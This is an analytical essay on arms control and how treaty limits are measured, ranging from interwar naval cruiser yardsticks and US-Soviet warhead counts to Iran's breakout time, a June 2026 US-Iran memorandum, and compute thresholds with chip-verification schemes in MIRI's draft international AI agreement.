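In his doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) studied 29 European agreements between rivals since 1918, covering tanks, ships and troops. He asked when the stronger side accepts a loss of relative strength, and found that only seven of the agreements altered the status quo. The rest preserved the existing military balance or froze the armies where they stood.

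His theory is that a stronger state gives up some of its advantage when it thinks the region is fairly safe, thinks the military balance is unstable, and is struggling to pay for its lead. He treats a shortage of resources as necessary but not sufficient. His predictions were right in 23 of the 29 cases, only one more than if he had always predicted "no change". But he correctly predicted four of the seven cases where change occurred, all of which the simpler guess would have missed.

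These results fit the selection argument, because most of the agreements required the stronger side to give up little of what it had. But Lippert compares each agreement with the balance of forces when the parties signed, while Downs and his colleagues compare a treaty with what would have happened later without it. Two states that freeze their forces just before a planned build-up may be giving up a great deal, even though the freeze leaves the existing balance unchanged.

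Cold War talks on conventional forces help to separate the effects of negotiation from those of political change. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began negotiating over troop numbers in central Europe in 1973. The talks ended in February 1989 without an agreement, after more than fifteen years of regular contact between diplomats had produced neither reductions nor an end to the hostility. New talks opened the following month, and the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. Soviet policy had changed in the meantime, and Gorbachev was now willing to accept equal limits, which required his side to give up far more weapons.

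The CFE Treaty was meant to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack, according to its preamble. Its members destroyed tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other heavy weapons and inspected one another for years. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union broke up that December, so it is hard to say how much of the calm of the 1990s the treaty caused. Its inspections and data exchanges didn't keep relations from getting worse later. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, during disputes over NATO's enlargement and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and left in 2023.

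Lippert argues that this failure contributed to the war in Ukraine, though he doesn't claim it was the only cause. He thinks Russia would have had much less reason to invade in 2014 or 2022 if it had been happier with its military balance against NATO. His argument is persuasive if Russia's leaders acted mainly out of fear of NATO. If they mainly wanted to control Ukraine, a more favorable balance might have made an invasion more tempting.

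### The case against political effects

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, makes a forceful case against expecting arms control to improve relations. Dodge argues that states arm because they distrust each other, so limiting their weapons does not remove the distrust. In her view, states can easily reduce their forces once hostility fades, but until then a hostile government will refuse any limit that matters to it or break the limit later. She relies on the strategist Colin Gray, who concluded that arms control capable of solving a state's security problems is "either impossible or unimportant".

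Dodge thinks believing in the political benefits of talks also does harm. Democracies come to value the negotiations themselves, so they make concessions to keep them going, overlook violations and put off rearming. Meanwhile, the other side uses the talks to limit the weapons it fears most.

The Cold War cases support her view that political change came first. Fifteen years of talks on troops in Europe achieved nothing until Soviet policy changed, and the INF Treaty also followed a change in Moscow. Compliance seems to have depended on politics too. At the symposium Trachtenberg moderated, the former US official Susan Koch compared violations of arms agreements by four countries: Germany between the wars, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended well. After years of denying that its radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, Moscow admitted the violation and dismantled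 the radar under Gorbachev.

The Washington treaty fits Dodge's argument less well. She says the naval agreements did little or nothing to improve relations with the expansionist powers, but relations with Japan, which signed the treaty, were better for most of a decade. Her chapter on the subject deals mainly with Germany, which didn't sign and whose arms limits the victors of 1918 had imposed. She is more convincing when she quotes Churchill, who said in 1932 that disarmament talks had "intensified the suspicions and the anxieties of the nations" by making leaders compare their weapons, a fair description of what happened in the Japanese navy.

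Gray's formula is also hard to test because it can explain almost any result. If a treaty between rivals seems to contradict it, his followers can say that the treaty was unimportant or that the states weren't very hostile. A fair test needs a measure of how hostile the states were before they signed. In 1921, for example, the United States and Japan distrusted each other enough to build battleships against each other, yet they agreed to scrap many of them.

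Dodge's main recent example is New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. During the Senate hearings that year, Steven Pifer, a former ambassador, said that relations had improved substantially since the talks began and that the treaty was a major reason. Dodge responds by citing Russia's invasions of Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The invasion of Georgia came before the talks, so it isn't evidence that they failed. She made a better objection at the symposium, where she granted Pifer's claim for the sake of argument and asked what such an improvement was worth if Russia invaded Ukraine four years later.

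New START was also a weak test of whether limits can change a rival's policy. Dodge quotes a Russian expert, Vladimir Dvorkin, who said that only the United States would have to reduce its arsenal. If he was right, the treaty had almost no depth for Russia, and there was little reason to expect it to change Russian behaviour. Dodge also notes that Russia had more deployed warheads in 2022 than when the treaty took effect, but by the State Department's counts the number rose only from 1,537 to 1,549.

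Dodge also says that the US armed services stop thinking about weapons that a treaty prohibits, and that Congress is reluctant to fund even permitted research that might offend a treaty's "spirit". She writes that limits on strategic missile defence spread to shorter-range defences, which were not the subject of the ABM Treaty. If she is right, arms agreements change institutions, but they change those of the more law-abiding side most. People who judge agreements by their political effects have to count this as a drawback. It can be exaggerated, though, since American support for missile defence outlasted the ABM Treaty.

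### Iran after 2015

Iran's record after 2015 offers a test of the hope that the JCPOA would strengthen the country's moderates and soften its foreign policy. In University of Maryland polls, about three quarters of Iranians approved of the deal in August 2015, but by the end of 2016 a similar share said it had not improved people's living conditions. By late 2019, after the United States had reimposed sanctions, fewer than half still approved.

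The moderates also did well in the first elections after the deal. In February 2016 President Rouhani's allies won all thirty of Tehran's seats in parliament, though not a majority nationally, and in May 2017 he was re-elected with 57 per cent of the vote. Hard-liners then won parliament in 2020 and the presidency in 2021. The American withdrawal in May 2018 had discredited Rouhani's main achievement, but protests over prices and jobs had already spread across the country the previous winter. The 2020 and 2021 elections are also a poor guide to opinion because the Guardian Council, which vets candidates, disqualified many moderates, and fewer than half of eligible voters took part. In 2024 voters elected Masoud Pezeshkian president. He wanted new talks with the West, so support for engagement had survived the deal's failure.

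Moderates had less success outside the nuclear field. According to SIPRI, Iran's military spending rose by more than a third between 2014 and 2017, as sanctions eased. Iran kept testing missiles, sent more forces to Syria in late 2015 and continued to support the Houthis in Yemen. In October 2015 Khamenei banned further negotiations with the United States. None of this broke the JCPOA, which Joseph faults for leaving out missiles and allied militias. Iran had been fighting in Syria for several years before the deal, though money from sanctions relief may have made that intervention easier to sustain.

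Personal contacts between the negotiators plausibly kept at least one incident small. In January 2016 the Revolutionary Guard captured ten American sailors who had strayed into Iranian waters. Kerry and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, who had spent two years negotiating with each other, spoke several times by telephone, and Iran released the sailors within a day. In 2007 Iran had held fifteen British sailors and marines for almost two weeks, though the circumstances of the two cases differed. The working relationship depended on Kerry and Zarif themselves, and Kerry left office a year after the incident.

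The United States left the Iran nuclear deal less than two and a half years after sanctions relief began. That was long enough to show that the deal would not quickly change Iran's regional policy, but too short to test whether it would bring the slower change that some supporters had expected over fifteen years.

### The June 2026 memorandum

In June 2026 the US and Iranian governments tried the opposite order to the JCPOA, settling the fighting first and leaving the nuclear limits for later. *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) gives the 14 points of their memorandum as an American official read them to reporters. According to *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz* (Turan, 2026), an official said on 15 June that Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament had signed it. Later accounts name Trump and Pezeshkian as the signatories.

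The table compares the main promises with the situation on 17 August, when the 60-day deadline for a final deal passed. The description of that situation comes mostly from ETV Bharat's *60-Day Deadline For An Iran Peace Deal Is Expiring* (2026).

| Subject | Promise in June | Situation in mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | An immediate and permanent end, including in Lebanon | US and Iranian attacks had resumed in June and died down in late July; the truce in Lebanon mostly held |
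| Strait of Hormuz | Iran arranges safe passage for merchant ships, free for 60 days | Traffic was a small fraction of its pre-war level |
| US naval blockade | Ends within 30 days | Back in force |
| Iranian oil exports | The US waives sanctions at once | The US had cancelled the waivers |
| Enriched uranium | The parties agree on a method, at minimum dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision | No sign of detailed talks |
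| Future enrichment | Left to the final deal | No sign of detailed talks |

The Trump administration called the memorandum far superior to the JCPOA, and supporters of the memorandum made a largely political case. An official told reporters that it gave "a structure for how our negotiation, our relationship will operate". He said that the more Iran cooperated on its nuclear programme and cut its funding of militant groups, the more it would be welcomed into the world economy. He added that the Gulf states, which had disliked the JCPOA, supported the memorandum.

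Critics objected that Iran would benefit before meeting its commitments. CBS News' *Here's how Trump's memo of understanding with Iran compares* quotes Nikki Haley, Trump's former ambassador to the UN, who wanted "zero sanctions relief day one". An official had said that the release of frozen funds would depend on verifiable milestones, but the memo promised immediate waivers for oil exports. Trump denied any obligation to invest in Iran, although the memo committed the United States to develop, with its regional partners, a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion.

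The memorandum contained little that could be judged by capability. It set no limit on centrifuges or enrichment levels. Iran was only to keep its nuclear programme as it was, at a time when inspectors couldn't check whether it did. Diluting the uranium enriched to 60 per cent would have been a large gain, but the parties had not yet agreed how or when to do it.

The order of the steps also made nuclear talks depend on the ceasefire and the strait. Under Point 13, negotiations on the final deal would start only once both sides had begun to carry out the terms on fighting, the blockade, shipping, oil waivers and frozen funds, and they had to keep doing so. The shipping terms were vague. Iran promised its "best efforts" on safe passage and was to discuss the strait's future administration with Oman, and its leaders took this as recognition of their control. The US military protected another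 route along the Omani coast. According to The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires*, Iran regarded that route as a violation and struck ships that used it.

On 26 June US aircraft attacked missile and drone stores and coastal radar in Iran after a drone hit a cargo ship, AsiaOne's *US strikes Iran in response to attack on cargo ship* (2026) reports. Each government accused the other of breaking the agreement. These strikes came 11 days after the official announced the signing, so Araghchi slightly overstated the pause when he later said that fighting resumed after 15 days, a figure that Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* repeats. Indirect talks in Doha ended on 1 July with no sign of progress towards a lasting peace. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) says that the negotiators spent the talks on issues they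 had supposedly resolved two weeks before.

The agreement broke down the following week. Projectiles hit three tankers on 7 July, and within hours the United States revoked the licence for Iranian oil sales, according to WSVN's *US launches new strikes against Iranian targets*. The United States launched more strikes early the next day, and Trump declared the memorandum "over". The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis of 25 July, which found that the parties had violated nearly all of the memorandum's 14 points.

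Selection explains the signing fairly well. Boxerman reports in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal* that analysts think Trump wanted to wind down an unpopular war, while Iran stood to gain oil income and a say over the strait. Both governments wanted a pause on terms each could interpret in its own way, and neither had to change its aims to sign.

The failure seems to have made the next agreement harder to reach. In November Trump complained, "We make a deal, and then they break the deal the next day," according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran talks*. Iranian officials made much the same complaint about Washington. In August Iran had asked for more than it accepted in June. Its conditions for reopening the strait included reparations, an American military withdrawal and an end to sanctions. The broken agreement may have hardened Iran's position, but by then Iran had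 also learned how much pressure it could apply by closing the strait.

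## What happens when negotiators bargain over one number

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noted that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. He was writing about the money supply, which became a worse guide to the economy after governments set targets for it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

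An arms treaty deliberately turns a measure into a target. Analysts can learn something about a rival's strength by counting its missile silos, as long as the rival has no reason to care about the count. Once a treaty limits silos, the rival has a reason to get more destructive power out of each one, so the same count represents a stronger force than it used to.

A single number can also mislead even when nobody is trying to get around it. It may leave out part of the danger from the start, or it may describe the risk at only one moment, even though that risk will change over the life of the agreement. It also depends on assumptions, and negotiators can end up arguing over those instead of the weapons.

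### Making unlike cruisers comparable

Cruisers were fast warships, smaller than battleships, that scouted for the fleet and protected or raided merchant shipping. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Navies began building cruisers up to these limits, and *Time* magazine observed in 1927 that the treaty had produced a new type of "super-cruiser". By then the British Empire was building thirteen, Japan had eight under construction or planned, and the United States had started two of the eight that Congress had authorised, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991). The treaty's limit on battleships had also moved the competition to other ships. France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battleship allowances, according to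 the publisher's description of Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*.

Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits, but the conference failed. The Americans had few overseas bases, so they wanted large, long-range cruisers with eight-inch guns, and they proposed at most 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain. The British had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, so they wanted at least seventy cruisers, most of them small, and strict limits on the large type. Their cruisers would have come to about 600,000 tons.

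Even the existing battleship ratio depended on the unit. The Americans learned at Geneva that the British had been using a different kind of ton. By the standard method, the British battle fleet came to about 604,000 tons, which made the agreed 5:5:3 ratio closer to 6:5:3. The comparison also depended on whether one counted ships, guns or weight of shell. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, the US fleet under the 1922 treaty had fewer battleships than the British but about 8 per cent more heavy guns, and those guns could fire only 95 per cent of the British weight of shell.

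In 1928 Britain and France suggested limiting only cruisers with guns of seven inches or more. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, expected this to start a race to build cruisers with smaller guns. "We must not close the spigot and leave the bunghole open," he wrote, as quoted in the history *Peace and Disarmament*.

Jones then helped to devise a way of counting both types. In February 1929 he suggested a formula for converting cruisers with six-inch guns into equivalents of the large type, and in April the American delegate Hugh Gibson proposed it in public as a "yardstick" based on displacement, age and guns. A simple version would be:

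equivalent tonnage = tonnage × age factor × gun factor

Jones valued a six-inch gun at 0.96 of an eight-inch gun, because its crew could fire it faster. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60 per cent of its original value. The General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised the navy secretary, said 50 per cent. A twenty-year-old British cruiser of 7,000 tons with six-inch guns would count as 4,032 tons on Jones's figures, or 3,360 tons using the Board's figure for age. Over ten such ships, the difference would equal one new cruiser of the same type.

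The Americans disagreed among themselves, and they also disagreed with the British. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, thought one large cruiser equalled between two and a half and four and a half small ones, and once wrote that large cruisers were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". His navy mostly wanted small ones. Jones had spent years insisting that America needed eight-inch guns, and now argued that six-inch guns were nearly as good. Both men may have been sincere, but each put a high value on the ships the other side wanted, which would make those ships use up more of the other side's allowance. MacDonald compared the two governments to the fox and the stork in the fable, who each served dinner in a dish that only the host could eat from.

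By late July 1929 the governments had agreed to be equal "in combatant strength", as US Secretary of State Henry Stimson wrote in his telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, but they hadn't agreed how to measure it. The Americans kept the values in their formulas secret from the British. The General Board complained that the age and gun factors were subjective, and considered plain tonnage more dependable. Stimson and President Hoover had hoped the yardstick would simplify matters, but they backed away from it because they feared endless technical argument. Stimson later spoke of its "futility" and recalled that Jones himself had dismissed it as camouflage.

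The dispute eventually came down to whether the United States should have 18 or 21 large cruisers, and at the London conference of 1930 it accepted 18. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the resulting allowances as 180,000 tons of large cruisers and 143,500 tons of small ones for the United States, and 146,800 and 192,200 tons for Britain. The two governments had failed to agree on a yardstick for whole fleets, but the treaty did set an exchange rate for three ships. The United States could swap each of its last three large cruisers for 15,166 tons of small ones. If it swapped all three, its total would match Britain's 339,000 tons.

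### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

American and Soviet negotiators had the same difficulty with nuclear forces. In *The Crisis in Arms Control*, Jacobson (1984) called comparability the main technical obstacle to limiting arms. If each country gave up one army or marine division, the United States would lose more than 5 per cent of its 19 divisions and the Soviet Union less than 1 per cent of its 191. He also asked how many divisions Moscow should give up in return for one American aircraft carrier.

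The first agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, avoided such conversions by freezing launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines. Each side could count these by satellite without the other's permission. The freeze left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. Senator Henry Jackson thought this unfair and persuaded Congress to insist that any later treaty set equal limits.

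The launcher count left out how many warheads each missile carried. Engineers had learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. By the late 1970s the United States had replaced the missiles in 550 silos with ones that carried three warheads, and those in 496 submarine tubes with ones that carried about ten. These 1,046 launchers could once hit about one target each, but now they could deliver around 6,600 separately aimed warheads, even though the United States hadn't added any launchers. The Soviet Union first tested such missiles in 1973 and soon put up to ten warheads on its largest ones.

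The freeze didn't cause all of this. The United States began deploying multiple warheads in 1970, two years before the agreement, and Nixon had chosen not to pursue a ban on them. Eric Edelman, a former US defence official, argues in CSBA's *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021) that arms control often ratified programmes that officials on both sides wanted for other reasons. But the freeze left adding warheads as one of the easiest ways to expand an arsenal, and both sides did so.

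The extra warheads also made a first strike more tempting. When every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each silo it destroys. A missile with ten warheads can threaten several silos, each of which may hold another ten warheads. Crises therefore became more dangerous even though the number of launchers stayed nearly the same.

By the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), negotiators were counting several things at once. The table gives the two governments' own data for September 1990 and the treaty's ceiling for each side. Throw-weight is the load a missile can carry.

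| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Which side led | Ceiling for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | Soviet Union, by 11% | 1,600 |
| Warheads, by the treaty's counting rules | 10,563 | 10,271 | United States, by 3% | 6,000 |
| Warheads on missiles only | 8,210 | 9,416 | Soviet Union, by 15% | 4,900 |
| Throw-weight of missiles | 2,361 tonnes | 6,626 tonnes | Soviet Union, almost three to one | 3,600 tonnes |

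The Soviet Union relied on large land-based missiles, so it led easily in throw-weight. The United States had put more of its forces on submarines and bombers, and it had a small lead in warheads only if bombers are counted. American critics of the talks, such as the former negotiator Paul Nitze, stressed throw-weight because a missile that could carry a heavier load could later be fitted with more warheads. That was a reasonable worry about the future, but the number of warheads was a better measure of what either side could do at the time.

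Counting rules can also make a precise number misleading. The New START treaty of 2010, which expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads but counted every bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. An American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so ten B-52s could carry 200 weapons but counted as ten. Edelman points out that the rule allowed both sides to add warheads under a treaty that was supposed to reduce them. The justification for the discount is that bombers take hours to arrive and can be recalled, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. Undercounting them may therefore be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about stability, but it shouldn't be to someone who cares about how many cities a war would destroy.

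### A year of breakout time

In the Iran talks, breakout time served as the yardstick, combining centrifuges, stockpiles and enrichment levels in one figure. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* (Beasley and Mehvar, 2024) describes it as a clock that let negotiators relate the pace of Iran's programme to the lifting of sanctions. Iran resisted the concept at first, but by the end of 2014 it had accepted that Washington would not agree to a breakout time of less than a year.

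The negotiators then argued over how to estimate breakout time. The Americans kept their calculations classified and the Iranians made their own, so agreeing on a breakout time of one year didn't settle which limits would achieve it. From February 2015, US energy secretary Ernest Moniz and Iran's atomic energy chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, both trained in nuclear science, worked out limits that both governments could accept.

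Politicians in both countries had narrowed the subject further, from breakout time to the number of centrifuges. The Crisis Group called breakout time an "appealingly simple criterion" for Congress, but complained that members paid too much attention to centrifuges, only one of the things that determine it. A simple number also helped people who wanted the talks to fail. In Walsh (2014), *A misconception that could scuttle nuclear talks with Iran*, a board member of an American group that campaigns against nuclear weapons described how they could use it without openly opposing a deal. American opponents demanded so few centrifuges that Iran would probably refuse, while Iranian hard-liners demanded so many that no American negotiator could agree.

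Negotiators gave less weight to research on the bomb itself. The IAEA was investigating Iran's past weapons work during the talks, but the six powers didn't make the deal depend on what it found. The final text banned several activities that could help to design a bomb, without specifying how inspectors would check. Judging the deal by breakout time made these gaps easier to accept, because a full account of Iran's past work would not have changed the breakout estimate. The United States also had other reasons for not pressing harder, including its belief that it already knew what Iran had done.

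The same problem applied to secret sites. The Crisis Group pointed out that North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania had all tried using secret sites, and that Iran had declared its plants at Natanz and Fordow only after Western intelligence exposed them. A limit on the machines at Natanz may even give a government more reason to build a secret plant, since it can't expand in the open. That would be an example of Goodhart's law, but nobody has shown that the JCPOA had this effect.

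The public argument focused more narrowly on breakout time than the agreement itself did. The agreement let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium ore for 25 years and the production of key centrifuge parts for 20. Neither provision lengthens the estimated breakout time for a declared plant, but both make it harder to supply a secret one.

The "one year" figure also applied only to the first decade. Beasley and Mehvar note that the negotiators did not derive the expiry dates directly from breakout time, although those dates determined how long it would stay at a year. Leaving the time limit out of the headline gave Donald Trump his best line of attack. In 2016 he said that Iran could keep the terms and still get a bomb by "running out the clock". An honest headline would have included Obama's own admission that breakout time might later fall almost to zero. People could then have argued about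 their real disagreement, which was whether a decade was worth the concessions.

### The demand for a full inventory

If a single number leaves out too much, one remedy is to list everything before negotiating. Ruhe (2026) proposes this for Iran in *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran*, published by JINSA in July 2026. He argues that American policy, from the JCPOA to Trump's memorandum, concentrated on known enrichment sites and ignored the rest of the programme.

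Before the United States enters nuclear talks, he wants Iran to declare all its nuclear material, centrifuges, secret sites and weapons research, past and present. Iran would also have to accept inspections at any time and place, including military bases, provide live video from every nuclear site, and give the IAEA access to the staff and documents it asks for. Inspectors would then visit the declared plants, the new plant at Isfahan and the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain. Talks would begin only once the IAEA judged that it could account for the programme.

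Ruhe argues convincingly that attention has again narrowed too far, this time to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By his count, before the attacks of June 2025 Iran also had enough material for two bombs in uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and for five more in uranium enriched to at most 5 per cent. He adds that, according to Grossi, only about two thirds of the 60 per cent stock was at Isfahan. If that is right, the rest would be enough for about three bombs, and a deal to remove the Isfahan stock could leave it untouched.

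His account of the JCPOA is less reliable. He writes that it didn't require a full inventory of Iran's centrifuge infrastructure. That is literally true, but the deal's first annex did require Iran to list all its rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest parts to make, and let inspectors count and number them. He also says that the deal didn't make Iran account for its natural uranium, but the same annex required Iran to give inspectors the information they needed to verify its stock of uranium ore concentrate.

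Ruhe calls Israel's 2018 seizure of the nuclear archive a watershed, while Beasley and Mehvar write that the documents Netanyahu presented contained nothing unknown to the international community. Ruhe has the better argument about the archive's later importance, because leads from it prompted years of IAEA inquiries, and inspectors found traces of processed uranium at three suspected sites.

The most important part of JINSA's position is the order of the steps. Ruhe's preconditions would require Iran to reveal the location of everything it has left to countries that have twice bombed it, before it gets anything in return. Even a government that wanted a deal would probably refuse. Ruhe himself calls a settlement "highly unlikely" and describes a military alternative in detail, with strikes on nuclear sites, supply networks, scientists and officers. In practice, the proposal is close to a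 case for not negotiating and is best judged as one.

The inventory doesn't have to come before talks. Grossi, whom Ruhe quotes in support, said that a deal without detailed verification would be "an illusion of an agreement". That is a reason to put inspections in the agreement, but it doesn't show that they must come first. The parties could sign and then hold back most of the sanctions relief until inspectors had checked Iran's declaration, much as the JCPOA delayed relief until the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps. Ruhe worries that governments that have signed a deal become reluctant to endanger it by pressing for answers. Fixed conditions for each stage of sanctions relief would reduce that risk, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

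### What a crude number is good for

The yardstick was a poor measure, but it did some good. Britain and the United States had barely discussed cruisers since the failure at Geneva, and the British delegate, Lord Cushendun, welcomed Gibson's proposal because it gave them something new to talk about. Braisted credits it with bringing the two governments back to negotiations and eventually to agreement. When Jones defended it in London, he said it was meant only for particular building programmes at a particular time.

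Beasley and Mehvar similarly argue that an estimate of breakout time doesn't have to be accurate to be useful for comparing two proposals, as long as it is calculated the same way for both. A shared figure also makes trades possible. Iran could keep several thousand centrifuges, which mattered to its leaders, because it gave up almost all its enriched uranium. Without a common measure, the Americans would have had more trouble explaining why that was a fair exchange.

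Sometimes the figure doesn't need to be accurate. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (October 1929) called the new Anglo-American parity "a fiction" and added that this didn't matter if both countries kept the pact they had just signed renouncing war. That was right for Britain and the United States, which were unlikely to fight and mainly needed a formula that neither public would find humiliating. But a fictional balance could be disastrous with an enemy that might attack.

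Legislators and voters also need something they can check. The Thames Star's *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* (1929) reports that Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, wanted a treaty that people could read and understand. The result met his standard fairly well. According to a newspaper report, *First Lord Explains*, the British navy minister summarised it for the House of Commons in a few numbers. Britain would cancel three large cruisers, the United States would finish no more than fifteen before 1936, and Japan would stay at twelve.

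These numbers were easy to check, but they made the cuts look larger than they were, because some of the ships had only been planned. The Poverty Bay Herald (1930) noted that the five large cruisers the United States might give up existed "exclusively in blueprints". Simple figures help a legislature only if it is also told the baseline, such as the existing fleet or the planned one.

Simple limits make cheating easier to see. The JCPOA's text set limits such as 300 kg of uranium and 5,060 centrifuges, not a breakout time, so when Iran passed the 300 kg limit in July 2019, inspectors could confirm it at once. If the limit had been a one-year breakout time, the parties could have argued for months about whether Iran had broken it. Breakout time was useful for choosing the limits but would have been a bad limit itself. Neither the limits nor the breakout estimate is enough on its own to judge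 whether the agreement was worth having.

### One ceiling or several?

Using several measures can help a great deal, depending on how negotiators combine them. They can merge the measures into one index, as the yardstick did, or set a separate ceiling for each:

one index: w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>x<sub>3</sub> ≤ L

separate ceilings: x<sub>1</sub> ≤ L<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> ≤ L<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> ≤ L<sub>3</sub>

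Here each x is a quantity, such as the number of launchers or warheads, each w is its weight, and each L is a limit. To use an index, the parties have to agree on the weights, and each has a reason to favour weights that suit its own forces. They can sign an agreement with separate ceilings even if they disagree about how much throw-weight matters.

The 1991 START treaty set separate ceilings, including one on warheads and one on throw-weight. The warhead ceiling closed the gap left in 1972, because putting more warheads on each missile now brought a side closer to a limit. The throw-weight ceiling required the Soviet Union to cut its throw-weight by almost half, while the United States was already below the limit.

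More limits still give states more boundaries to exploit. The 1930 naval treaty classed cruisers as large if their guns were bigger than 6.1 inches and small if they were not. Japan then built the *Mogami* class, nominally small cruisers, each with fifteen guns of exactly that size. It replaced those guns with eight-inch ones at the end of the decade, after it had left the treaty system. Negotiators also have to agree on each limit, which can take time. The START talks opened in 1982, the Soviet side had broken them off by January 1984, and the treaty was not ready until July 1991. Most of that delay was political, but the number of things to count probably added to it.

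Several measures taken on the same day also have the same weakness as a single one, because they can all look good in the first year even if the limits expire in the fifteenth. A schedule of the limits and their expiry dates addresses this better than adding another measure.

The more useful measures also tend to require more access for inspectors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos by satellite, but checking how many warheads sat on a missile required inspectors at the other side's bases, which Moscow accepted only under Gorbachev. A longer list of measures would improve a future agreement with Iran only if inspectors could return to check them.

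## Compute thresholds as a measure of AI agreements

Training compute is a crude measure, like battleship tonnage, and its supporters like it for a similar reason: a developer can calculate it in advance and an outsider can check it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, would rather limit what AI models can do. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* therefore uses compute instead.

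The chips for a large training run are also hard to hide. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

In principle, inspectors could check a compute limit without learning a developer's secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a data centre could keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on computers both sides trust, then check that the chip-hours not accounted for were too few for a forbidden run. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so a group of 128 with a slow outside link could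 keep serving users but would be of little use for a large training run. Most of the methods reviewed still needed years of research in 2024, though Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors inside the data centres could often make up for missing technology.

The lower the threshold, the more of a centre's computing inspectors must account for. At the speed MIRI assumes, a centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, needs about 28 hours to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To rule out a run of that size in a given month, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the centre's chip-hours. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> would take the same centre nearly four months, so inspectors could leave far more chip-hours unaccounted for and still rule it out. A high threshold is therefore much easier to check, but it leaves less room for error about what is dangerous.

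### MIRI's draft agreement

The fullest proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that MIRI published in November 2025. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition against superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt in development might have to last for decades, and they admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

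The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would have to submit their code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> would need no permission. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> would apply to post-training, including any further training of models that existed before the agreement. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Because chips can do less precise arithmetic faster, the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in standard 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

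Scher and colleagues chose 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because they expected models trained with that much compute to be safe with the methods of 2025, and it left some margin for better methods. The limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train V3, and a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI didn't think the much larger models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. It wanted the limit far below them because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and it called even 10<sup>24</sup> "a gamble".

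The monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless. Supervising runs above the threshold would also help the coalition notice if training methods were improving despite the agreement.

The post-training limit deals with models trained before the agreement would take effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues saw no way to stop people from using these models, but thought governments could prevent large changes to them.

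### Finding the chips

Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They would count broken chips as working until the coalition certified their destruction.

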